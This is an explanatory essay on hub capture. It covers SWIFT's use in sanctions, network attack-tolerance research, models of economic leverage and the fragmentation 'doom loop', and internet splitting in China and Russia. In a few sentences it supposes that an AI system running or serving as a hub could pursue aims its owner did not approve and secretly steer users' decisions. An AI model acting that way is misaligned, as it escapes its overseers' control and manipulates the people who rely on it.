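# Deliberate fragmentation and diversity as a defense against hub capture

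## What is hub capture, and how could splitting or diversifying a network prevent it?

A hub is a network node through which a large share of other parties' flows or decisions pass. Bank payment systems, internet platforms and widely used AI models can all be hubs. Hub capture happens when someone controls a hub and uses it against those who depend on it, for instance by refusing them service, reading their traffic or changing what they receive.

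The two broad defenses are fragmentation and diversification. Fragmentation cuts or restricts links so that the network splits into separate parts and no hub reaches everyone. Diversification keeps the links open but spreads use over several independent suppliers. Either can lower a hub's leverage, which is the most its controller can demand before users would rather lose access. Leverage depends on each user's outside option, which is what the user can still achieve after losing the hub.

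Much of the thinking on this subject comes from international relations, where the standard example is the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (SWIFT). This Belgian cooperative carries payment instructions between banks. Most global financial transactions now rely on its messages, though it does not move the money itself, according to Stamegna and Boehm (2022) in *Russia's war on Ukraine*, a European Parliament research service briefing.

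### Why networks grow hubs

Until the 1970s, banks sent instructions abroad by public telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. The First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, built its own messaging system and hoped other banks would adopt it. Its competitors in Europe and the United States worried about becoming dependent on it, and a group of them built SWIFT as a shared alternative (Farrell and Newman, 2019, *Weaponised interdependence*). When SWIFT sent its first message in 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. The banks had avoided one potential hub by creating another, which became far larger than any of them had planned.

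Economies of scale explain part of this growth. A secure messaging network costs a lot to build but little to extend, so a large one can serve each bank more cheaply than a small one. A network is also worth more to each member the more banks it reaches, which economists call a network effect. A bank choosing a network would pick the one most of its partners already used, making that network more attractive to the next bank.

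Network scientists model this process as preferential attachment. A newcomer links to an existing node i with probability kᵢ/Σkⱼ, where kᵢ is the number of links i already has and the sum runs over all existing nodes. A node with 30 links is ten times as likely as a node with 3 to receive the next link. After many arrivals, a few nodes hold a large share of the links.

Regulation can also increase dependence on a hub. SWIFT refused access to the French postal company La Poste on the grounds that it was not a traditional bank. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT held a monopoly and had to open its network, and even more institutions came to depend on it.

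Being better is not enough for a rival to displace an established hub, because many users would have to switch at the same time. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected global networks to become less lopsided as other hubs filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman argue that finance and the internet have become more lopsided instead. They grant that some markets, such as oil, are diversified enough that no single point controls them.

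### Chokepoints and panopticons

Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can use a hub as a weapon. The chokepoint effect is the power to deny others access to the hub or penalize them for using it. The panopticon effect is the power to watch what passes through it. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few observers can see everyone else.

SWIFT has served both purposes. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the data. The subpoena was especially hard to resist because SWIFT kept a duplicate data center in Virginia. For years the Treasury secretly searched the records for signs of terrorist financing. Europeans protested when they learned of the program, but the EU's dominant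 political coalition quietly accepted it as long as the United States shared the results.

The chokepoint came into use in 2012. On March 15, *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP* added a paragraph to the European Union's Iran sanctions that prohibited companies from supplying financial messaging services to listed Iranian banks. Two days later SWIFT disconnected some 30 of them, by DW's count in *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012). SWIFT's chief executive, Lázaro Campos, called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented" in the company's announcement (2012). Part of the pressure came from Washington, where a Senate committee had adopted language in February that would have let the US government sanction SWIFT itself.

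Iran's foreign minister later made ending the ban a top priority in the negotiations over the country's nuclear program, and many of the banks regained access after the EU took them off its sanctions list in January 2016. Farrell and Newman take this as evidence of the hub's power. The episode is suggestive, but the ban was one of several sanctions in force at the time, so we can't tell from it how much the loss of messaging contributed on its own.

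Ten years later, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU turned to SWIFT again. On March 2, 2022, it decided to exclude seven Russian banks as of March 12. The European Commission described the decision as closely coordinated with the United States and the United Kingdom in *Ukraine* (2022). Sberbank and Gazprombank, two of Russia's major banks, stayed connected because they handled most payments for the EU's gas and oil imports, as DW reported in *EU excludes 7 Russian banks from SWIFT* (2022). A hub's controller may also depend on its users, which limits how much it can pressure them. SWIFT disconnected more Russian banks in June 2022 and again in 2025.

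Each such use, or even the threat of it, gives others a reason to look for alternatives to the hub. Western governments threatened to cut Russia off from SWIFT after the 2014 Ukraine crisis. That October, Vladimir Putin said that more and more countries were setting up alternative payment systems and trying to depend less on the dollar.

A state does not automatically gain both powers by having a hub on its territory. The United States is home to the dominant internet companies and used them to gather intelligence on a vast scale, yet it largely refrained from cutting other countries off. According to Farrell and Newman, this was because Washington lacked the legal tools to make internet companies exclude foreigners, though it could make banks do so, and because several administrations believed that an open internet served American interests. SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium, and the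 United States might have struggled to act in 2012 if the EU had firmly objected.

### Who can capture a hub, and what they can do with it

A hub's owner can capture it, just as a state can. In November 2018, SWIFT suspended certain Iranian banks. On its sanctions page, SWIFT justifies the suspension by the stability of the global financial system and, unlike in 2012, cites no EU order. Farrell and Newman describe the suspension as a response to threatened US sanctions, at a time when the EU wanted the banks to stay connected. SWIFT made the decision itself, but much of its motive came from the US threat.

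An intruder can capture a hub without owning it or having legal authority over it. For example, the US National Security Agency tapped the data that Google sent between its data centers in different countries, without the company's knowledge. An AI system could also capture a hub it ran, if it pursued aims that its owner had not approved. The AI might operate a payment network, or it might be the hub itself, as when thousands of firms rely on one model to make decisions.

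Any of these captors can do three kinds of harm: cut-off, surveillance and hidden steering. The first two correspond to Farrell and Newman's two effects. In hidden steering, the controller alters what users receive so that they act differently without noticing. This is hard to do through SWIFT, because the sender and the receiver can compare the messages it passes on. It is easier with a search engine, which chooses what to show, or an AI model, which composes its own answers, because a user with only one supplier has no other result to compare.

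### What happens when a hub goes down

A captor who shuts down a hub does far more damage than an accident at a randomly chosen node. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) measured this difference by simulating two networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. The even network connected nodes at random, and most had about four links. The hub-heavy network grew by preferential attachment, which gave a few nodes very many links and most nodes few. The researchers then removed nodes, either at random or starting with the best connected, and tracked the average number of steps on the shortest path between two nodes and the size of the largest cluster that remained connected.

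Randomly removing 5% of the hub-heavy network's nodes did not lengthen its average path, because random removal mostly hits nodes that few paths run through. Removing the best-connected 5% instead doubled the average path length, and removing about 18% this way broke the network into small pieces. The even network broke up at about 28%, and it made little difference whether the removals were random or targeted.

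Maps of real networks broke up sooner. A map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, each representing a network under a single administration, fragmented after losing the most connected 3% of its nodes. A sample of 325,729 web pages fragmented after losing the top 6.7%.

Some of these figures need adjusting. *Nature*, which published the paper, printed an erratum in January 2001, and a review by Albert and Barabási later that year, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, gives different numbers for random failures. In the review, the Internet map keeps its average path length with up to 60% of its nodes removed at random, compared with 2.5% in the original paper. The review also gives a formula for the share of nodes that must fail at random to break up an even network, 1 − 1/k, where k is the average number of links per node. With four links per node, that share is 75%, far above the 28%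 in the original simulation. The Internet map's breaking point under attack stayed at about 3%, so the contrast between random failure and attack still holds. Cohen and colleagues (2001), in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, also calculated that sabotaging a small fraction of the sites is enough to disrupt networks of this type.

It is less clear how well the model fits real infrastructure. The model assumes a power law, in which the share of nodes with k links falls off as a fixed power of k. In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2018) looked for this pattern in 927 network data sets and found the strongest possible evidence of it in 4% and the weakest in 52%. But a network can have hubs without following a power law, and Farrell and Newman's argument only requires that links be very unequally distributed.

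*Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* (2005) contains a more practical objection. The Internet map shows business relationships between network providers, and it is unclear what physically "attacking" one of them would mean. The map also leaves out how routing systems detect and respond to breaks.

A captor who wants to watch or steer a network will keep its hub running rather than remove it. Another figure from Albert and colleagues is more relevant to this kind of capture. In a small example with 130 nodes, the five best-connected nodes directly reached more than 60% of the hub-heavy network, compared with 27% of the network whose links were spread more evenly.

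### Splitting and diversifying a network of ten users

Suppose ten users all exchange messages with one another, making 45 pairs, and every message passes through one hub, A. A second hub, B, could be added under separate control. The table compares several ways to arrange the network.

| Arrangement | Pairs that can normally communicate | Pairs left if A's controller cuts its users off | Pairs A's controller can watch |
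|---|---|---|---|
| All ten on A | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Five on A and five on B, with no link between the hubs | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Five on A and five on B, with the hubs linked | 45 | 10 | 35 |
| All ten on both hubs, half of each pair's messages through each | 45 | 45 | 45, but half the messages |
| All ten on A, with B ready as a spare | 45 | 45, after a delay | 45 |
| All ten on A and on a copy of A with the same owner | 45 | 0 | 45 |

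Fragmentation means removing the link between the two groups. This limits A's reach to its own five users, but 25 of the 45 pairs immediately lose contact, even if no one ever captures a hub. The five users on B now depend entirely on B.

Diversification keeps all 45 pairs in contact, but how well it protects users depends heavily on which of them can choose their supplier. When five users rely on A and five on B, the population looks diverse because each hub holds half the market. But A's five users can't switch to another hub, so A's controller can threaten each of them much as before.

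If all ten users are instead on A but each also has a working account with B, the network is a monoculture by market share, meaning that everyone relies on the same system, but any user can leave. Provided that B is a good substitute, a threat to cut them off gives a captor little leverage, because they would lose little beyond the delay of switching. The spare accounts don't protect against surveillance, since A still carries every message until the users switch. Market share therefore indicates how many people a captor can hit at once, but not how much each would lose, which depends on their ability to switch.

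Using both hubs regularly also helps users detect hidden steering. If the hubs are AI models that give advice, a user can ask both the same question and look into any disagreement. This works only if the two models do not err or mislead in the same way.

Using a second supplier is also different from keeping a second copy, which adds redundancy but not diversity of design. If a machine at A fails, an identical machine can take over, but it has the same software flaws and the same owner. SWIFT's duplicate data center in Virginia kept a second set of records, but it also made the US Treasury's demands harder to refuse.

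How B should differ from A depends on who or what users fear will capture a hub. Separate ownership is enough to protect against an owner who abuses its position, but it does not help against a government with jurisdiction over both companies or an intruder who knows a flaw in software that both hubs run. If users fear an AI system with its own aims, a second copy of the same model would probably share those aims, and even models from different developers may fail on the same cases.

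## How much leverage does a hub lose when a second supplier exists?

In the ten-user network, a spare account with hub B weakened hub A's threat to cut its users off. In practice, the size of this effect depends on how good the alternative is and how much of the market the hub controls. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) combines these two factors in a formula and uses it to estimate the leverage of the United States and China over other countries.

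In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman studied how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain power over its neighbors. He argued that both sides can benefit from trade while one needs it far more, which gives the other power. He advised small countries "not to have too large a share of their trade" with any one great power. To measure the danger, he devised an index that adds up the squares of each partner's share of a country's trade. Economists now call it the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, but few know he meant it for nations rather than firms, according to *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), an article in the IMF's magazine.

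A country that buys 90% of a product from one supplier and 10% from another scores 0.82 on the index. With a split of 80% and 20%, the score drops to 0.68. These scores are the same for steel as for payment services, even if buyers can replace steel much more easily. The new formula also accounts for how easily buyers can switch and what they can get at home.

### How a threat becomes leverage

The basic model has one dominant country, called the hegemon, and many smaller ones. The hegemon runs a global financial service, such as a payment system. Banks in the other countries can use this service, a domestic one, or a mix of the two. The global service improves with use anywhere in the world, while each domestic service improves only with use in its own country.

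The model then runs in three stages:

1. Each government sets taxes, subsidies and restrictions on its own banks' purchases. It can't change them later.
2. The hegemon makes each foreign bank a take-it-or-leave-it offer. To keep its access, the bank must make a payment and change which services it buys. The payment can also stand for a political concession.
3. The banks accept or refuse, and then production and consumption take place.

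A bank accepts the hegemon's demands if V − T ≥ V°, where V is its profit with access, T is the cost of the demands, and V° is its outside option, here its profit without access. The hegemon's leverage is therefore V − V°. If a bank would earn 100 with the global service and 60 without it, the hegemon can demand up to 40. In the model, the hegemon always demands the full 40, so the bank ends up with 60 whether or not it keeps access.

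In the Macro Musings podcast interview *Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger on Geoeconomics and its Policy Implications*, Maggiori gives the real example of the United States asking a European firm to give up profitable Chinese 5G technology. The firm will agree only if losing what America offers would hurt it more than giving up the technology. If it could get the same things from another supplier, it could ignore the request.

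Since a bank ends up with only the value of its outside option, its government wants that option to be as good as possible. The hegemon gains from widening the gap between its own service and the home services, either by improving its own or by making the others worse. In the model, it uses some of its leverage to make foreign banks rely less on their home services. Those services then lose scale and become poorer substitutes, which gives the hegemon more leverage.

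*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), an earlier model by the same authors, also traces a hegemon's power to its ability to coordinate threats across separate economic relationships. China's Belt and Road Initiative, for example, offers developing countries loans, infrastructure and manufactured goods as a package, and a country that defaults on the loans risks losing all three. A second lender would help less than it seems, because the country could still lose the infrastructure and manufactured goods.

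### What a cut-off does to prices

When a hegemon withholds its supply, the target has to make do with the remaining suppliers. The model measures the damage by how much more the target must spend to get the same benefit from its foreign purchases. The cost of this foreign basket is multiplied by

(1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1))

where ω is the share of the country's foreign purchases that the hegemon controls and σ is the elasticity of substitution between foreign suppliers. If one supplier's price rises by 1% relative to another's, buyers shift the ratio of what they buy from the two by about σ percent.

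In the model, the basket's price is a sum raised to the power 1/(1 − σ). The sum has one term per supplier, proportional to that supplier's share of spending. Removing suppliers with a combined share of ω leaves a fraction 1 − ω of the sum, and raising that fraction to the same power gives the formula above.

The hegemon's share of foreign supply matters much more where suppliers are hard to replace. This is the case for financial services, where σ is set at 1.78. If the hegemon controls 90% of the foreign supply, a cut-off multiplies the cost of the basket by 10^(1/0.78), or about 19. At 80%, it multiplies the cost by about 8. For all other goods and services, σ is set at 6, and the same two shares multiply the cost by only about 1.6 and 1.4.

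These figures apply only to foreign purchases, and most countries buy most of their financial services at home. On average, countries in the 2019 data spent 5% of their total on financial services and bought 17% of those services abroad. At these averages, losing a hegemon with 90% of the foreign supply makes home and foreign financial services together about 1.8 times as expensive. That raises the overall cost of inputs by about 2.9% and lowers profits by about 11%.

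The full formula for leverage includes both steps:

leverage = β/(1 − β) × Σ s × ln[1 − f + f(1 − ω)^((η − 1)/(σ − 1))]/(1 − η)

The sum runs over two sectors, finance and everything else. For each sector, s is its share of total spending, f is the fraction of that spending that goes abroad, and η is the elasticity of substitution between home and foreign supply. η is assumed to be half of σ, because research on trade suggests that home products are worse substitutes for foreign ones than foreign products are for each other. β, which governs returns to scale, is set at 0.8, so that a 1% rise in input costs lowers profits by about 4%.

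The loss is a share of producers' profits, not of national income. Profits are about a fifth of income under these settings, so a country losing 11% of profits would lose roughly 2% of its income.

### How much leverage the United States and China have

Clayton and colleagues calculated leverage from 2019 data on trade in goods and services and on what each country produced for itself. They calculated it for each hegemon alone, then for each hegemon with a coalition that joins its threats. The American coalition includes the euro area, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and several others. The Chinese coalition consists of China, Russia, Belarus, Syria and Iran.

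The table shows estimates for six countries, in log points of producers' profits, with the part due to finance in brackets. Small values are close to percentages, but 37 log points is a loss of about 31%.

| Target | United States | American coalition | China | Chinese coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 13.8 (3.8) | 25.7 (8.2) | 2.9 (0.1) | 3.0 (0.1) |
| United Arab Emirates | 6.5 (4.6) | 37.2 (26.6) | 4.9 (1.1) | 5.7 (1.3) |
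| Singapore | 6.2 (2.1) | 34.0 (13.6) | 7.8 (3.1) | 8.2 (3.2) |
| Israel | 3.5 (1.3) | 17.0 (8.4) | 1.6 (0.1) | 2.0 (0.1) |
| Vietnam | 1.4 (0.3) | 12.0 (1.4) | 6.8 (0.1) | 7.0 (0.1) |
| India | 1.3 (0.4) | 4.9 (1.0) | 1.7 (0.1) | 1.9 (0.1) |

Each hegemon has the most leverage over countries near it or closely tied to it. Neither has much leverage over the other, because large economies make more of what they need at home. The United States could impose losses of 0.6 log points on China's producers, and China could impose losses of 1.0 log points on American producers.

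Nearly all of China's leverage comes from goods. Finance contributes far more to American power than its 5% share of spending would suggest. But in the paper's tables, it outweighs everything else in only four of the 36 countries listed for the United States alone, and only in the United Arab Emirates for the American coalition. This supports a weaker claim than the one in the abstract, that American power "relies on financial services".

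The gap between the first two columns shows how much American leverage depends on allies. The United States alone provides an average of 22% of the financial services that countries buy abroad, while the coalition provides 78%. With these averages, the formula gives about 1.1 log points of leverage from finance for the United States and 7.2 for the coalition, so three and a half times the share produces more than six times the leverage. A European bank is therefore a useful second supplier only if it would keep serving customers that Washington wants to cut off. In 2018, SWIFT stopped serving Iranian banks, as Washington wanted.

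### Why a rival with a tenth of the market can matter

Leverage grows faster the closer a hegemon gets to full control. In their magazine article, Clayton and colleagues therefore expect America to lose more power as a Chinese payment system grows from 1% to 10% of the world market than from any similar gain afterwards. They are answering a common argument in Washington that a Chinese system with a 10% share would be too small to matter.

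The next table tests this for finance, using the average spending shares above. The last column assumes that home services can replace foreign ones as easily as foreign services can replace each other, so η equals σ.

| Share of foreign finance controlled | Cost of foreign finance after a cut-off | Leverage, weak home substitute (log points) | Leverage, strong home substitute (log points) |
|---|---|---|---|
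| 99% | 367 times | 26.3 | 4.7 |
| 95% | 47 times | 15.6 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 19 times | 11.5 | 4.3 |
| 85% | 11 times | 9.2 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 8 times | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 2.4 times | 3.1 | 2.3 |

Under the paper's settings, the hegemon loses more than half its leverage when its share drops from 99% to 90%. Losing the next ten percentage points removes a third of what is left. The rival gains little, since a 10% share gives it only about 0.5 log points of leverage. A country can therefore escape much of the hegemon's pressure without coming under much pressure from the rival.

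But in the last column, the same drop from 99% to 90% lowers leverage by only about a tenth. A country that can fall back on good services at home is already hard to coerce, so a foreign rival adds little to its safety. The claim about the first tenth is therefore strongest for countries that have poor home alternatives or buy almost everything abroad. The paper's appendix shows that total leverage falls when home substitutes are better, especially in finance.

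A government could gain as much by making an existing alternative easier to switch to, for example through common message formats, as by moving a large part of its business there. If σ for finance were 3 instead of 1.78, with η still half of σ, a hegemon with 90% of the foreign supply would have about 3.1 log points of leverage, no more than it would have with half the supply at the original elasticity.

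Economists do not know these elasticities well. For transport equipment other than cars, one published estimate is 1.37 and another is 9.93. If a hegemon controlled 90% of the foreign supply, a cut-off would make the basket about 500 times as expensive under the first estimate, but only 1.3 times as expensive under the second.

The formula also measures alternatives by what buyers already spend on them. It would give no weight to a spare supplier that is ready but carries no traffic, although such a supplier removed most of the hub's leverage over access in the ten-user network. On the other hand, a supplier with a tenth of the market may lack the capacity to take on everyone else's customers. The model assumes that each target is too small to affect world prices, so one country can move all its business to the rival without raising the rival's prices. If a hegemon cut off many countries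 at once, the rival might not be able to serve them all.

Russia is the paper's main example. After the 2014 sanctions, it built its own bank messaging system, SPFS, and connected to Chinese payment systems. In one dataset, the American coalition's share of Russia's imported financial services fell from about 93% before 2014 to about 84%. The paper estimates that this drop and lower Russian spending on foreign finance together roughly halved the coalition's financial leverage, and that the drop in share alone would have reduced it by about a third.

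Their magazine article says that the coalition's power over Russia "greatly diminished" and uses this to help explain the muted effect of the 2022 sanctions. The paper's appendix compares four versions of the data, which differ on both the size and the sources of Russia's imports, and one shows only a slight decline in the coalition's share. They conclude there, more cautiously, that Russia has probably become less dependent but that the evidence is inconclusive.

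If the formula is roughly right, countries can protect themselves without giving up most of their trade. Clayton and colleagues recommend diversifying the few sectors where dependence is highest and alternatives are scarcest. Many Western companies already follow a similar rule, "China + 1", by keeping at least one supplier outside China.

### The fragmentation doom loop

Governments may go much further than that. Suppose the bank earns 100 with the global service and 60 without it. Its government then bans the global service and subsidizes the home one. The home service improves as all the country's banks move to it, and the bank's profit rises to 70. The ban costs the country nothing, because the hegemon would have taken the extra value of access anyway.

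In the basic model, every government reasons this way and bans the global service. In the example, each country keeps 70 and the hegemon gets nothing, whereas each country could have kept 100 if none had expected to be coerced. The paper proves that all countries would be better off without coercion, even if their governments still did not coordinate their policies.

A country that keeps 70 by leaving is worse off than it would be without a hegemon's threats, but better off than if it had stayed and kept 60. So the model does not imply that countries should tolerate coercion to preserve the global system.

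One country's exit also makes others more likely to leave, which is the "fragmentation doom loop". If a government taxes the global service, its banks use it less, which makes it less useful to banks everywhere. The hegemon then has to give up more to keep them on it. Eventually, banks in every country use the global service less and their home services more. The same can happen when a hegemon pushes others away from a rival's network. When the United States pressed European countries to reject Huawei's 5G equipment, the technology also became less attractive to countries that Washington could not pressure directly.

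The paper describes the complete split as an extreme result. In its general model, governments only move toward a split, and in some cases they should do nothing. If prices are fixed and one firm's choices do not affect another firm's productivity, no policy can improve a country's outside options. Protection makes the most sense in sectors with large economies of scale, such as payments, information technology and AI, but splitting the market is also most wasteful in those sectors.

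Other work suggests that a self-reinforcing loop of switching need not start. *Geopolitical Fragmentation, Sovereign Debt, and Dollar Dominance* (Benguria, Rojas and Saffie, 2026) studies countries that convert dollar debt into Chinese yuan. Each conversion makes the yuan debt market deeper and cheaper to borrow in, which encourages more conversions. In the model, conversions cascade only if this effect is stronger than the differences in countries' yuan revenue. If those differences are large, the countries best placed to switch do so and the rest stay with the dollar.

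Splitting might also change the risk of war, which Clayton and colleagues' model leaves out. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) models countries that negotiate to keep a dispute from becoming a war. The amount the two sides trade affects how much they would lose by fighting, and that loss affects both the chance of peace and the concessions needed to reach it.

### Why a hegemon might limit its own power

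In the doom loop, the hegemon loses everything by demanding too much. Suppose it could credibly promise to take only 10 from each country instead of 40. Each country would then keep 90 by staying, compared with 70 by leaving, and the hegemon would collect 10 from each instead of nothing.

Clayton and colleagues prove that if the hegemon commits to taking a small enough fraction of what each bank earns with access to the global service, both the hegemon and the other countries do better than under a full split. Governments still tax the service as a precaution, but the hegemon then uses its demands to cancel out the tax, so banks use the service as much as they would without a hegemon.

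The paper interprets the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization partly as promises of this kind. By accepting common rules, the United States gave other countries a reason to stay in a system it dominated. This explains how a hegemon could gain from such rules, but it does not show that the institutions arose for this reason or that they constrained the United States. The model also assumes that the hegemon keeps its promise. Once other countries depend on the system, the hegemon is tempted to demand more, and they may anticipate this.

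According to the paper, such promises have become less believable, and both China under Xi Jinping and the United States under Donald Trump have used economic threats on a much larger scale than earlier governments did. There are signs that targets respond by building alternatives. The researchers used language models to analyze companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms had increased their domestic research and development in response to American export controls on semiconductors.

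### What the estimates leave out

The estimates are for the medium run, when firms hit by a cut-off can freely shift their purchases among the remaining suppliers but no one has time to build a new payment system. In the first days, before firms have found replacements, a hub may have much more leverage. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) models this shorter period by holding prices fixed, and uses past sanctions to check whether the country that imposes them tends to be the more powerful one.

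Over many years, leverage should shrink as countries build alternatives. The model doesn't include construction times, so we can't use it to estimate how early a country must start. SPFS shows why this matters, because Russia began developing it years before the 2022 sanctions.

Constant elasticities are another simplification, since they imply that suppliers are equally easy to replace whether a country loses a few of them or nearly all. With the low value used for finance, the estimated loss becomes infinite if every foreign supplier withdraws, even though the country still has its home services. The paper acknowledges that varying elasticities would be more realistic in such extreme cases. The figures at 95% and 99%, which make the first tenth of the market look so important, are therefore the least reliable in the table.

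Broad categories can hide chokepoints. For example, China may control nearly all the supply of a rare earth that chipmakers need, but this hardly affects an average over all goods. The estimates also leave out Chinese parts in products that other countries export, such as Vietnamese goods sold in the United States.

The model also assumes that the hegemon loses nothing by carrying out a threat, because each bank is tiny compared with the market. This is reasonable for a small bank, but not for Sberbank or Gazprombank, which the EU spared in March 2022 to protect its own energy imports.

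Finally, only one country in the model can make threats. *The Great Game* (Clayton and colleagues, 2026) gives two hegemons this power. A country that buys from both can use each as its outside option against the other. This helps it most when the hegemons try to contain each other, because their opposing demands partly cancel out. If they accommodate each other, their demands can add up and the country may be worse off.

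A hegemon can also make the second supplier less useful. American limits on selling advanced chips to China, for instance, could make Chinese AI products more expensive or less capable. Countries that counted on those products as an alternative to American ones would then have a worse outside option, even if they never bought chips themselves. According to the model, hegemons have the strongest reason to do this when their products are close substitutes, which is also when a second supplier would otherwise protect its customers best.

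## Has splitting the internet freed countries from foreign hubs?

Splitting the internet has freed countries from some foreign hubs but not from others. China, Russia and Iran have made it harder for foreign internet companies to cut off, watch or steer their populations. But all three still rely on foreign hardware, and their governments have gained similar powers over their own citizens. Several European governments are instead replacing American software in their own offices while leaving the network open.

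### What counts as a splinternet

A splinternet is an internet divided into national or regional parts with different rules, services or technical controls. *Internet Fragmentation*, a World Economic Forum paper (Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter, 2016), describes three kinds of division. In technical fragmentation, conditions in the infrastructure keep computers from fully exchanging data. In governmental fragmentation, a state's policies constrain or prevent certain uses of the internet, for instance by blocking a news site. In commercial fragmentation, a company's business practices have the same effect, as when a video service turns away viewers from some countries.

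The paper lists 28 examples of fragmentation, many of them ordinary. A firewall that protects an office network counts as technical fragmentation, though few people would want to remove it.

The internet governance scholar Milton Mueller, in *Internet Fragmentation Exists, But Not In the Way That You Think*, objects to the term "fragmentation". The internet has always consisted of separately run networks, each free to decide what traffic it accepts, so in one sense it was fragmented from the start. But all these networks use the same protocols for addressing and moving data, and Mueller sees nothing that could displace them. A country that adopted incompatible protocols would lose contact with everyone else. The same need for compatibility also slows improvements. Hill's review of Mueller's book on the subject, *States, Governance, and Internet Fragmentation*, mentions Mueller's example of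 IPv6, a newer addressing standard that has spread slowly because so many users were still on the old one.

Mueller uses the term "alignment" for states' efforts to make a global network fit national borders. He finds pressure for it in Germany, Brazil, Britain and the United States as well as in authoritarian countries.

A government that only filters traffic can restore access quickly, and it can block some people and not others. Alignment therefore gives a state finer control than a technical break would, though the effect on someone who can't open WhatsApp is the same whether the cause is a government order or an incompatible protocol.

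### How a country separates its network

A government usually starts with the gateways, where cables carry traffic across the border. If a few state-controlled carriers run all the gateways, the government can slow or stop foreign traffic with a handful of orders. In the ten-user network, this would be like cutting the link between hubs A and B, which the government could restore at any time.

Filtering is more selective. Network equipment can block the sites on a blacklist or allow only those on a whitelist. Users can often get around a blacklist with a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts their traffic and sends it through a server elsewhere, so censors also try to detect VPNs. The VPN provider Amnezia told Pedler (2026), in *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown*, that Russian filters look for combinations of clues, including packet sizes, the timing of the first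 exchange between two computers and unusually busy servers.

The domain name system translates a site's name into the numerical address that computers use. A country with its own copy of this directory has some protection against a foreign cut-off, because it can keep domestic sites reachable if foreign name servers stop responding. The government can also use the copy to hide sites by returning false addresses for them.

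Data-localization rules make companies store or process data inside the country. The mildest rules require only a local copy, while the strictest also ban sending the data abroad. Local storage makes it harder for a foreign government to withhold the data, but easier for domestic police to demand it.

Domestic platforms give people an alternative when the government blocks a foreign service. But these platforms still run on chips, servers and operating systems, which most countries import.

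### China's home-grown platforms

China has replaced foreign internet services more thoroughly than any other large country. It blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2009. In 2010, Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results and redirected users to its Hong Kong site. China later blocked Google's services too. Chinese users search with Baidu, send messages and pay with WeChat, and shop on Alibaba's sites.

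American internet companies therefore have little leverage over most people in China. Losing access to Google or Facebook would change almost nothing for these people, and the companies see little of their traffic. China has about a billion internet users, enough to give its own services the scale that makes home services good substitutes in Clayton and colleagues' model.

Chinese internet companies may not have needed the country's filters to succeed. Yandex in Russia and Naver in South Korea competed successfully with Google, though neither country blocked it. Language, local knowledge and an early start may also explain part of the Chinese companies' success. But the filters did ensure that foreign rivals couldn't win the market back.

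China still depends on foreign suppliers for advanced chips and the machines that make them. Blocking websites doesn't remove American limits on chip sales. Apple also still supplies many of the country's phones, and Microsoft supplies the operating systems for many of its computers.

For Chinese citizens, the state has become the hub. It can order domestic platforms to delete posts, close accounts or hand over messages, and its filters leave users few alternatives to those platforms. Freedom House, an American group that scores internet freedom from 0 to 100, gave China a 9 and Iceland a 94 in its 2025 report.

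China has also begun to supply these methods to other countries. TechRadar's *Global internet freedoms deteriorated (again) in 2025* reports that it is helping Pakistan build a similar filtering system. The system may give Pakistan some control over American platforms, but Pakistan will need a Chinese supplier for the equipment.

### Russia's sovereign internet

Russia mostly left foreign apps alone until its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but it had already prepared to restrict them. Its 2019 "sovereign internet" law, Federal Law 90-FZ, required network operators to install equipment that lets the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, analyze and filter traffic.

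The restrictions later became much broader. Since 2025, the FSB security service has ordered carriers to shut down mobile internet in various regions for days at a time, on the grounds that Ukrainian drones can use it to navigate. In March 2026 an outage in Moscow lasted nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026). Amnezia, a VPN provider with an interest in drawing attention to disruptions, counted 80 of them in 36 regions between September 15 and October 20. But residents whom Pedler interviewed also described frequent outages. In some smaller cities, they said, mobile internet now works only for whitelisted sites.

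Russia has also blocked WhatsApp, restricted Telegram and backed a domestic replacement, MAX, from the technology company VK. In July 2026 the major mobile carriers agreed to stop charging for the data MAX uses (The Moscow Times, 2026, *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger*). By then MAX had overtaken Telegram in reach, with 86.2 million people using it in June, according to the research company Mediascope (Проскура, 2026, *Max обошел Telegram по охватам и стал самым популярным мессенджером в России*).

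A deputy head of the digital ministry in Tatarstan, a Russian region, acknowledged that restrictions on other messengers had made MAX popular, though he added that so many people wouldn't use it if it were thoroughly inconvenient (Вечерняя Казань, *В Минцифры Татарстана связали популярность «Макса» с запретом мессенджеров*).

Many Russians find ways around the blocks. In March 2026 they downloaded the five most popular VPNs 9.2 million times from Google's app store, 14 times as often as a year earlier. CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026) reports that by October, WhatsApp's audience on Android phones in Russia was growing for the first time since the blocks began. Some people install MAX on a second phone because they fear it could be used to track them, which VK denies. Two sources close to the Kremlin told Reuters that even officials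 loyal to the government do this, and one said that some remove the microphone and camera from the phone that runs MAX.

Meta, which owns WhatsApp, has lost leverage over Russians who have moved to MAX. The state has gained more leverage than Meta lost, because it influences both the main messenger and the network that people would need to reach another one. In a whitelist zone, people can switch only to services the government has approved.

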